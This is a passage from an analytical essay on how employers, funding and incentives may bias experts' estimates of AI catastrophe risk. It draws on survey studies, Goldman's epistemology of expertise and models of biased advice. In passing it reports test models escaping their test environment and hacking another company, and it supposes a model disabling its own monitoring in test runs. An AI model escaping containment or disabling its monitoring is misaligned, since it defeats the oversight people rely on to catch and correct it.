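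Their histories point strongly towards selection. Eleven of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, while 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. These changes nearly cancelled out, since undoing them gives 86 believers and 32 non-believers. The blog Skeptic Ink gives a second-hand account of earlier data from De Cruz in which the ratio of theists to non-believers was even higher before people encountered the subject.

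This evidence relies on people's memories of their own past beliefs, and it omits anyone who changed their mind and then left the field. Several respondents had lost their faith as undergraduates, before they specialised in anything. De Cruz recruited through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and warns that the link between theism and the specialism does not by itself show which causes which.

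De Cruz argues that self-selection alone gives a philosopher of religion little reason to doubt her own views, though it may surround her with people who agree and give her a false sense of consensus. That matches the worked example, where selection did not change any individual estimate. De Cruz thinks prejudice, meaning an inability to weigh the arguments fairly, is a more serious charge, but finds it less worrying because only 18% of survey respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. This is weak reassurance, because another 16.5% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and a person can become a more sophisticated believer while treating every objection unfairly.

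De Cruz also cites experiments in which theists gave higher ratings to arguments for God's existence and atheists to arguments against it. If safety researchers and lab staff read new evidence about AI in a similar way, people who joined with honest but different estimates could drift further apart without any pressure from their employers. *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion* describes the field as too partisan and too polemical, which one might expect if its members had drifted apart in this way.

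Selection can also leave some positions with nobody to develop them. De Cruz's sample included 80 Christians but only four Jewish theists and one Muslim, and the published work in the field concentrates on Christianity, generic theism and atheism. Reweighting the sample would give more weight to the one Muslim's opinion, but it could not supply the arguments other Muslim philosophers would have made. Reweighting AI risk estimates has the same limit if the people best able to argue that the danger is small never took up the subject.

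### Toxicologists and occupational health scientists

Many toxicologists work for a company that profits from their conclusions, which philosophers of religion rarely do. Toxicologists also have to judge danger from ambiguous evidence, usually by deciding what a study of rats or mice implies for people.

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarise an American survey, first published in 1992, of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did, a difference the paper calls an "affiliation bias". Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated part of the study in Canada in 1993 and reported the results in *Intuitive Toxicology II*. They wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology and received 150 replies. Both surveys included a question about whether we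 can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if there is evidence that it causes cancer in animals.

Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, had already put a similar question to 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, the specialists who monitor hazards at work. She asked whether a substance shown conclusively to cause tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans. Lynn interviewed them in person in New York, Cincinnati and North Carolina. Most were chosen at random from the rolls of professional bodies, and in most categories between 75% and 85% agreed to take part, far more than in any of the AI surveys.

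| Agreed that cancer in animals implies a risk of cancer in humans | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn's health scientists | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| American toxicologists | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canadian toxicologists | 42% | 58% | 56% |

Industry scientists were the least willing to agree in all three studies. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the 16-point gap between industry and university scientists is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. The gap is more persuasive when considered alongside the American result, which it repeats.

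The toxicologists' answers to a second question fit motivated reasoning better than general doubts about animal testing. Both surveys also asked about animal tests in general, without mentioning cancer. The American industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues that such tests predict effects on humans. In Canada the three groups were almost level, at 68% in both industry and government and 72% in universities. The gap appeared only when the test had found harm, whereas general doubts would have made industry toxicologists less confident on both questions.

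Agreement also fell among Canadian academics and government scientists, by about 13 and 12 points, compared with 26 in industry. Experience, rather than bias, could explain the larger drop in industry. If toxicologists in general suspect that animal studies exaggerate cancer risks, those with more experience of humans might suspect it most, and the Canadian industry staff did have more experience working with humans and testing products. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the affiliation effect was reliable but that separating its causes would take research designed for the purpose.

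*Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) analysed 312 questionnaires from members of the British Toxicology Society and again found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. As in Canada, women saw more risk than men. Employers can't have caused that difference between men and women by changing people after they joined, so toxicologists evidently bring some of their attitudes with them.

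The Canadian survey shows how personal views can affect technical judgments. Respondents read a table of results for a real but unnamed chemical and rated the evidence that it caused cancer in male and female rats and mice. Only eight people matched the majority of an official expert panel on all four ratings. Women were more likely to find evidence of cancer across the four studies, as were people who saw a high risk in nuclear power. Scientists can read the same table so differently that both their prior opinions and their employers' interests could influence their conclusions.

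Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, surveying the Swiss public and European risk assessors. Their stated aim was to compare the two groups, mainly on alternatives to animal testing, so the study does not test whether the gap between industry and government scientists has lasted.

Lynn came closest to an explanation because she also asked about politics. One of her other questions was whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. A threshold implies that some exposure is safe, which suits manufacturers. Most academics and 80% of industry scientists believed in thresholds, compared with 37% of those in government. Among respondents who had voted for Carter or Reagan in 1980, 63% of those who believed in thresholds had chosen Reagan, compared with about 30% of those who rejected them. Industry scientists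 were also more conservative. The gap between employers remained when Lynn allowed for age, region, religion and father's education.

These controls rule out some kinds of selection, but they did not include politics. Conservative scientists might prefer to work in industry, or years in industry might make scientists more conservative. Controlling for politics would not settle the question, because it would correctly remove a selection effect in the first case but hide part of the employer's influence in the second.

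None of these studies can show which group was wrong. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence for or against thresholds, so Lynn had no correct answer to compare the groups with. The figures are equally compatible with industry scientists being too relaxed and with government scientists being too cautious, although people tend to assume that a gap like this reveals bias in the company's experts.

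### Asking the same people before, during and after

All of the toxicology and occupational health studies questioned each person once. To separate the causes, someone would have to ask the same people for their estimates before they join an employer, while they work there and after they leave. If lab staff give lower estimates than other experts, each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause of the lower estimates | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
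|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already low | No change | No change |
| Learning from inside evidence | Typical | Fall | Stay low |
| Pressure on what people say | Typical | Fall | Recover |
| Pay or loyalty affecting what people believe | Typical | Fall | Recover slowly, if at all |

The estimates people give after leaving are important because a person who resigns stops being paid but remembers what she saw. If her estimate soon rises back to its earlier level, the employer was probably influencing it. If it stays low, she may have learned something or become used to the reassuring arguments, and her estimates alone can't show which. People who leave also aren't typical employees, since some leave because they are worried. Some keep shares in the company, so their financial interest doesn't end with the job.

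AI changes while people work at a company, so the study would need a comparison group answering the same question in the same months. The best comparison would be people who narrowly missed being hired or who turned down an offer, since they probably resembled the new employees at the start.

Such a study need not be large, because each person's earlier estimate serves as a baseline. If people's estimates typically vary by 0.7 in log-odds between surveys for unrelated reasons, 30 people who moved to labs would give a standard error of about 0.13. That is precise enough to detect an effect if the new jobs doubled or halved people's estimated odds, a change of 0.69 in log-odds.

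No published study appears to have tracked AI experts' risk estimates before and after a change of employer. LEAP's monthly panel is the most obvious place to start, but it would need to repeat its catastrophe question at intervals and record when panellists change jobs.

The indirect evidence about AI suggests that safety specialists give high estimates mainly because people who are already worried join the field. The Harvard audience, who had no common employer, gave even higher estimates, which fits that explanation. Alexander points out that some executives' warnings predate their companies, which is a small piece of before-and-after evidence against the idea that the companies' interests created those warnings. There is hardly any evidence about ordinary lab staff. The similarity between industry and university researchers in Field's survey might mean that working for a company has little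 effect, or that it lowers the estimates of people who started out more worried than most.

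## Which way do the incentives of each group push?

Since nobody has run that study, a reader who wants to correct for incentives has to guess their direction from what each group stands to gain. A wrong guess is worse than no correction. Suppose a lab employee's honest estimate is 7.7%, but her job leads her to halve the odds, so she says 4%. A reader who doubles the odds gets back to 7.7%, but one who believes that labs exaggerate the risk halves them again and gets 2%, with odds about four times too low.

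Suppose a reader knows the size of the distortion in an estimate but is unsure of its direction, and he measures his error by its square in log-odds. Shifting the estimate the wrong way doubles the error, which quadruples its square, so a full correction beats leaving the estimate alone only if he is more than 75% sure of the direction. A less confident reader should make a smaller shift. At 60% confidence, the best shift is a fifth of the full correction, which turns 4% into 4.6%.

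Few readers can claim 75% confidence, because every group has interests on both sides:

| Group | Interests that would raise its estimates | Interests that would lower them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-lab executives | Making products sound powerful; winning rules that burden rivals; legal cover from having warned investors | Share price; hiring; freedom from regulation and lawsuits |
| Frontier-lab staff | Importance of their own work; bigger budgets for safety teams | Shares; loyalty to colleagues; permission to speak in public |
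| Large technology firms | Sales of security products; rules that suit established companies | Sales of chips, cloud computing and AI products; freedom to release models |
| Safety organisations | Grants; status; a sense of purpose | Access to labs and their models; future jobs there; credibility with officials |
| Advocacy groups | Donations and attention, for groups that campaign on catastrophe | The same, for groups that campaign against regulation or on present harms |
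| Academics with company funding | Company grants for safety research | Other company grants; computing power; consulting work |
| Academics without it | Grants from foundations worried about AI; press coverage | Fear of ridicule; competition with research on present harms |
| Government institutes | Larger budgets and wider powers | Ministers who want growth; dependence on labs for access |

### Do labs play the danger down or up?

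On one reading, AI labs play down the risk. Investors pay more for a company they expect to grow without interruption, engineers prefer not to work on something that might kill their families, and a chief executive who called the product deadly would invite regulation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, supports this reading. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but tell him in private that they are afraid.

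Sam Altman's statements once seemed to follow the same pattern. In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when he was running OpenAI and it had become a valuable company, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. He may have changed his mind as he learned more. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Altman's tone has since changed again. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, he suggested that society might need AI development to slow (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

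The opposite view is that labs exaggerate the danger, either to advertise their products' power or to obtain rules that hurt competitors (regulatory capture). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He drew a comparison with the campaign for Prohibition, which was supported both by Baptists who sincerely opposed drink and by bootleggers who expected to profit from a ban. Later that year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

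David Sacks, a technology investor who became the White House's AI adviser, has made the charge most persistently. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article useful mainly for its quotations, collects his remarks. In May 2025 he said that Anthropic took legitimate concerns and publicised the most sensational version. That October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he predicted that a proposed testing body would make new models queue like drivers at an American licensing office. Wilcox's *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026) adds that Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if people distrusted open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

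These critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that new rules could burden, and LeCun's employer was giving its models away when he complained about restrictions on doing so. They may still be right, but a reader who discounts the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he owns shares in the company should discount theirs too.

The usual reply is that most large technology executives don't talk like this. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023 and said he had never worried about it. Zuckerberg and Huang were still arguing against broad slowdowns in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

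This is a good argument against the advertising theory, because if fear sold AI, Huang would have more reason than almost anyone to spread it. It is less effective against the capture theory. Rules that protect the leading labs would hurt their suppliers and the companies trying to catch up, so we would expect both groups to object if that theory were true. Elon Musk is an exception, since he supports a slower pace even though his lab isn't among the leaders.

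In a September 2026 post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they already led the field, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. If they refused, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture or an election-season scare. This test is less decisive than he suggests, because a lab that sincerely feared its rivals' carelessness would also refuse to stop alone. Agreeing would not prove sincerity either. Sacks argues in the same post that slowing down would be good business, because the companies face huge liability if a model enables a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably.

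Both readings could be correct, because a risk estimate combines a forecast of how capable AI will become with a judgment about whether people will keep it under control. A lab profits if people believe that its systems will be extremely powerful, and also if they believe that it can control them. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI by some date, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. His overall estimate is 8%. If salesmanship raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to 10%, he says 6%. If it lowers the second only to 15%, he says 9%. The same two motives can therefore lower or raise his overall estimate, and that figure alone doesn't reveal either distortion.

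### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic had to address both the public and its investors in October 2026, when it filed for its initial public offering. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

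People who think labs advertise danger can find plenty of it in Anthropic's IPO filing, but lawyers also have a reason to list every risk. Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and an investor who loses money can sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts that also suggest caution about judging alarm by length. Anthropic's risk section ran to about 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but the second longest, at 50,400, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

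In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes his newsletter as Zvi, came to the opposite conclusion from the same document. He argues that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. His complaint is about emphasis, which is easy to miss in 93 pages.

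According to Wilcox, investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion when the shares went on sale, despite the warning. Alarming statements may hurt a lab less than the first interpretation implies, or investors may not read the risk section.

### What lab staff may say

Unlike executives, most employees need permission to speak for themselves. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind explained in an online discussion that large companies tend to let employees talk to journalists only as long as the company trusts them to avoid embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher thought this was normal for any big company, and advised listeners to assume that nobody speaking to a large audience on an employer's behalf is being fully frank. A former OpenAI researcher replied that they had worried about making someone angry enough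 to fire them even when they hardly minded whether they stayed at the company.

OpenAI once had a stronger way to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Within days OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers, released most former staff from it and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has forbidden frontier developers to punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it gives those employees no right to tell a newspaper.

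These limits mostly lower estimates, but only those that people give under their own names. An engineer who says 5% on a company-approved podcast may answer 15% in an anonymous survey. A reader who raised both figures would overcorrect the second. The limits also vary between companies and people. Evan Hubinger, for example, publicly agreed with Coxon and gave his own high estimate while still leading alignment science at Anthropic.

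### What speaking out cost three people

How far a dissenter's warning counts as a statement against interest depends on what it cost, and the three best-known cases differ.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is the clearest. He could have protected his OpenAI equity by signing a promise to keep quiet. He didn't lose the money, because OpenAI changed its policy, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused to sign.

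Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He said Google had acted responsibly. Hinton was 75 and already eminent, so he gave up much less than an early-career researcher would have. He also had little to gain from raising alarm, which is perhaps more useful for judging his warnings than a sacrifice would be.

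Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the charge that he was advertising for his employer, but he would have lost those shares even if he had left in silence. By speaking, he risked his chances of working at a frontier lab again and the value of the OpenAI shares he still holds, which would presumably fall if governments acted on his warning.

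Coxon also gained a huge audience, and some critics think he had help. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. The news site Pirate Wires then obtained an email, dated the day after Coxon's announcement, in which a communications firm that represents prominent AI safety figures tried to book him for an interview. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account, contrasts the email with Coxon's reply of "Not at all" when Fox News asked him that same day whether he had worked with any third parties.

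Asianet Newsable points out that Pirate Wires did not show Coxon had invented his warnings. Hiring a publicist tells us little about whether a forecast is sincere. But if his denial was false, that matters for his account of his colleagues' private remarks, because readers have to take his word for most of them. He made no checkable accusation of hidden misconduct. He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would.

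### A letter that employers endorsed

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) shows what lab staff say when they have very little to lose by saying it. It warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it within days, roughly a hundred times as many as signed the 2024 letter asking for a right to warn the public.

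This time management was on their side. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI told Gold that it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", while Meta declined to comment. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who signed was therefore agreeing with management. The signature may still be sincere, but it is less informative than Kokotajlo's refusal because it required no such sacrifice.

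The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. Mowshowitz, a strong supporter, praises the organisers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for asking only that the world prepare to slow down, and for leaving out the full extent of the danger, so that people with different views of the risk could join. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one such signatory, from Google, who thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers having a plan to panicking.

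The signatures are good evidence that many lab employees expect AI research to accelerate and would like the option of slowing it, but they don't show anyone's risk estimate. The letter also didn't test an earlier prediction by the Google DeepMind researcher who described the media rules. That researcher doubted that even 50 lab employees would say publicly that everyone, including their own employer, should stop.

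### Do safety organisations need the danger to be large?

Critics say that safety organisations' income and standing depend on people believing in the danger. Andreessen's essay describes AI risk researchers as people paid to be pessimists. Defenders of the field reply that anyone who wanted money or fame would choose another career, and that people with these researchers' skills can easily find other work.

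The reply is convincing about why people join, because someone who turns down an engineer's salary to work at a non-profit probably believes in the cause. It is less so ten years later, when concluding that the risk is one in a thousand would mean losing her purpose and her reputation. Still, non-profits also have reasons to avoid the highest estimates. An organisation that puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% gives donors little reason to pay for research that will almost certainly fail, and one that wants to test a lab's unreleased models has reason to sound moderate.

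Critics have also examined who pays for the surveys. AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey produced the widely quoted median of 5%, has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of Effective Altruism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. For some questions, respondents had to suppose that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it might happen.

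Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people assume and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. Neither her essay nor the list of donors establishes whether the donors influenced the results. They didn't employ most of the respondents, so any influence would have to come through the questions or through who chose to answer. Dietterich's refusal is a small example of how who chooses to answer can affect the sample. Researchers could test the effect of the questions by giving half the sample questions written by sceptics and checking whether the median changes.

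Some funders have interests on both sides. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, observes that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. It also reports that a fund associated with him recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode AI, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts about Coxon. Even if he influenced these groups, we couldn't infer from his investment which way he pushed them. Rules that held back Anthropic's rivals would raise the value of his stake, while the sort of halt some campaigners want would lower it.

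### Universities and governments

A university affiliation doesn't guarantee a professor's independence. Dawn Song teaches at Berkeley, yet *Pacing the Frontier* lists her as a vice-president of AI research at Meta, so a survey could reasonably put her in either group. Academics who take company money may hesitate to alarm the company, unless the money is for studying the danger. Those who take none still have to impress their colleagues, and the doctoral student who feared looking like a crackpot had reason to keep a high estimate quiet. Researchers who study discrimination or privacy also compete with extinction research for attention and grants. Van Erven calls talk of extinction a smokescreen for more urgent problems. He may well be right, but his side of the field would also benefit if that view prevailed.

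Government institutes that test AI models can ask for more money if they find more danger. They also need the labs' cooperation to see models before release, and they answer to politicians. President Trump has rejected warnings of an AI catastrophe, so an American official with a high estimate has reason to keep it to herself. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks argues that politicians also have an incentive to amplify fears of AI during election season. An official's incentives could therefore reverse after an election, even if her employer and evidence stayed the same.

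## Is it a fallacy to judge an estimate by its source?

Whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity depends on the technology and on what people do with it, not on what any expert is paid. A critic might therefore say that readers should examine the reasons for an estimate and ignore who gave it.

This critic has two fallacies in mind. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. The circumstantial ad hominem is dismissing a person's argument by pointing to her circumstances, usually something she stands to gain. Someone who answers an argument with "She would say that, she works for a lab" commits both.

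### Arguments and testimony

An argument gives reasons that other people can check. Suppose a lab employee publishes the results, code and transcripts of a test in which a model disabled its own monitoring in 12 of 100 runs. A rival can rerun the test, and her employer has no effect on what he finds. Dismissing her result because of where she works would be a fallacy.

With testimony, listeners have to take the speaker's word. If the same employee says only that the risk is 4%, they have no calculation to rerun. A listener who moves his own estimate towards 4% does so because he thinks she is knowledgeable and honest, so he has good reason to care about anything that affects either, including her job. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe it depends partly on whether the speaker is a mathematics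 professor or a nine-year-old. The critic who wants to ignore sources would have to believe both speakers equally.

Most publications on AI risk mix testimony and argument. People usually give reasons for their estimates, but the reasons rarely determine the number, so two researchers who accept the same arguments can still give estimates of 2% and 20%. A bare probability is therefore mostly testimony, while a published evaluation is mostly argument, though readers still have to trust that the lab reported all the tests it ran.

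The reader's own knowledge matters too. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. An engineer may check every step of a technical argument that a senator has to take on trust. The senator can still watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent fails to answer hers, Goldman thinks the senator has some evidence that she knows more, even if he can't follow the details. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

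### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman's question is how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, and each is harder to use for AI risk than for most subjects:

| Evidence about the experts | Difficulty with AI risk |
|---|---|
| Their arguments, and how well they answer each other | Most published estimates come without a full debate |
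| Agreement from other experts | Many experts learned from the same sources |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | No qualification certifies skill at forecasting catastrophe |
| Interests and biases | Every group has them, often in both directions |
| Track records | Nobody can score a forecast of extinction |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Forecasts of human extinction never become checkable in this way.

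Goldman also accepts interests and biases as legitimate evidence, because they can distort sincere opinions as well as lead experts to lie. Under his narrow rule, a novice may trust one expert more than another if the novice has excellent evidence that the second is biased, no such evidence about the first, and no other basis for choosing. Readers of AI risk estimates seldom meet those conditions, since the lab employee and the safety researcher both have something at stake. He allows that a clear difference in the strength of two experts' interests still counts.

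Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because it is harder for outsiders to see. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves, and a novice who asks others in the field for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration. Critics accuse AI safety researchers of this, but the charge could equally apply to people who raise money by promising that AI will cure diseases.

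Goldman uses probabilities to show a related reason why agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and consults an expert who says "dangerous" 80% of the time when a system is dangerous and 20% of the time when it isn't. If she says "dangerous", the odds quadruple from 1:4 to 1:1, so his probability rises to 50%. If a second expert, equally reliable and working independently, says the same, the odds quadruple again and his probability rises to 80%.

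If the second expert is instead a loyal colleague who repeats the first expert's verdict of "dangerous" nine times in ten, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement leaves the probability at 50%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and a thousand of them would add nothing. A colleague who agrees nine times in ten when she is right but only six times in ten when she is wrong falls between the two extremes. His agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 60%.

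Goldman points out that a person can hear someone else's reasons, look for objections the other person missed, and agree only after answering them. If a safety researcher learned the case for AI danger from a famous essay, her agreement may therefore still be partly independent evidence, provided she would have rejected the essay if it had been wrong. Goldman does not think novices should assume this independence, because people in one field often share influences.

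The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives a list much like his. It advises policymakers who can't judge a technical claim to ask about the arguments, the experts' credibility, how many experts take each side, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Everyone's beliefs have causes

Learning why someone holds a belief is not enough to discredit it, because every belief has some explanation. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

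Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence on a person's belief irrelevant if it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Some causes of a belief also support it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. Similarly, good test results give a lab employee a reason to worry less, but liking her colleagues does not.

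Vavova argues that irrelevant influences sometimes undermine a belief and sometimes don't. Someone who finds out that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though he has learned nothing directly about Maine. Vavova thinks cases like this show that the opposing argument proves too much. That argument holds that irrelevant influences never undermine a belief, because a person either has good evidence or doesn't, and if she does, she can count herself lucky that her upbringing led her to the right answer.

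Another reply is that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. This is plausible for AI risk, where thoughtful people read the same papers and reach very different estimates. Vavova answers that an influence on someone's belief can still show that she has broken her own rules for weighing evidence. If a researcher demands strong proof that a model is dangerous but accepts weak proof that it is safe, bias may have led her to a conclusion that her own standards don't allow.

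According to Vavova, White thinks discoveries like Cohen's trouble us only because they come with something else, such as disagreement among intelligent people. On this view, a reader who has already averaged the lab employee's 4% with the safety researcher's 25% might have no further reason to adjust when he learns where they work, because the average already takes their disagreement into account. Vavova disagrees with White, and the hypnosis case seems to favour her, because it would be worrying even if nobody else had an opinion about Maine.

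The problem applies to the experts and also to the reader who discounts their estimates. His suspicion of labs may come from the newspaper he grew up with, or from a job in a university department that lost its best students to them. If he halved the weight of every estimate that had an irrelevant cause, he would halve every weight, and the weighted average would not change. To treat one group differently, he needs evidence that its circumstances lead to more error than other people's.

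A reader can judge how strongly an expert's affiliation influences her estimate by asking whether she would have given much the same estimate if the danger had been far larger or smaller. Someone hypnotized to name Portland would have named it whatever the truth was, but few jobs have so strong an effect. An employee whose pay makes her slow to see danger may still see it when it is obvious enough, so her estimates are still useful to a reader who understands how she is biased.

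### What a known bias does to advice

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 200 are dangerous. A neutral adviser, as reliable as the expert in the earlier example, warns about 160 of the dangerous systems and 160 of the safe ones, so half her warnings are correct. An adviser biased towards reassurance warns about only half of the dangerous systems (100) and 2% of the safe ones (16), so 100 of his 116 warnings, or 86%, are correct.

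His reassurance is worth less than hers. He calls 884 systems safe and 100 of them are dangerous, which is 11%. The neutral adviser calls 680 safe and 40 of them are dangerous, which is 6%. An adviser biased towards alarm has the opposite pattern:

| Adviser | Says "dangerous" if it is | Says "dangerous" if it isn't | Chance of danger after "dangerous" | Chance of danger after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
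| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Biased towards reassurance | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |
| Biased towards alarm | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |

Courts and ordinary listeners give extra credit to a statement against the speaker's interest. By the same logic, a reader who halves the weight of everything a lab employee says makes a mistake when she warns about AI risk. If he is right that her job makes her reluctant to give such warnings, he should trust them more than a neutral person's, and trust her reassurances less.

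A biased adviser can even be more useful than a neutral one. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed this for a decision-maker who wants the best outcome and knows that all advice is imperfect. Suppose an official will block a system only if the chance of danger exceeds 60%. The neutral adviser can never raise it above 50%, so the official will approve the system whatever she says. The adviser biased towards reassurance can raise it to 86%, which would lead the official to block the system. Calvert concluded that a rational person should sometimes prefer sources that lean the way he already does, even if they cost no less to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected objection from a plan's supporter can warn a leader of its dangers.

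The best adviser therefore depends on the decision. For an extinction risk, an official might reasonably block a system if the chance of danger is 5% or more. His initial estimate of 20% would lead him to block it, and he would still do so if the neutral adviser said "safe", because that would lower his estimate only to 6%. The alarmist is the better one to consult, because his "safe" would lower the estimate to 1% and lead the official to allow the system.

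### Limits of statements against interest

The 86% depends heavily on the assumption that the reassuring adviser almost never raises a false alarm. If he did so for 10% of safe systems instead of 2%, the probability after his alarm would be only 56%. An adviser might raise false alarms on purpose. Li (2007), in *Peddling Influence through Well Informed Intermediaries*, analyses advisers who want to push an agenda but also look objective. Such an adviser may occasionally make a statement against his apparent interest so that people trust him more later.

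A reader also has to consider how the speaker came to his attention. The calculation assumes that he chose the adviser before knowing what she would say. If a lab had 1,000 employees, each with a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, about 20 would be alarmed even if its systems were safe, and newspapers would interview those 20. If the systems were dangerous, about 500 would be alarmed. The reader could therefore learn a great deal from the share of staff who are worried, but almost nothing from the fact that a few are.

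### Advisers who expect a correction

So far, the adviser's error rates have not depended on what the reader does with the advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who anticipates the listener's correction. She knows the truth, the listener doesn't, and both know how far their aims differ. She can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't verify it.

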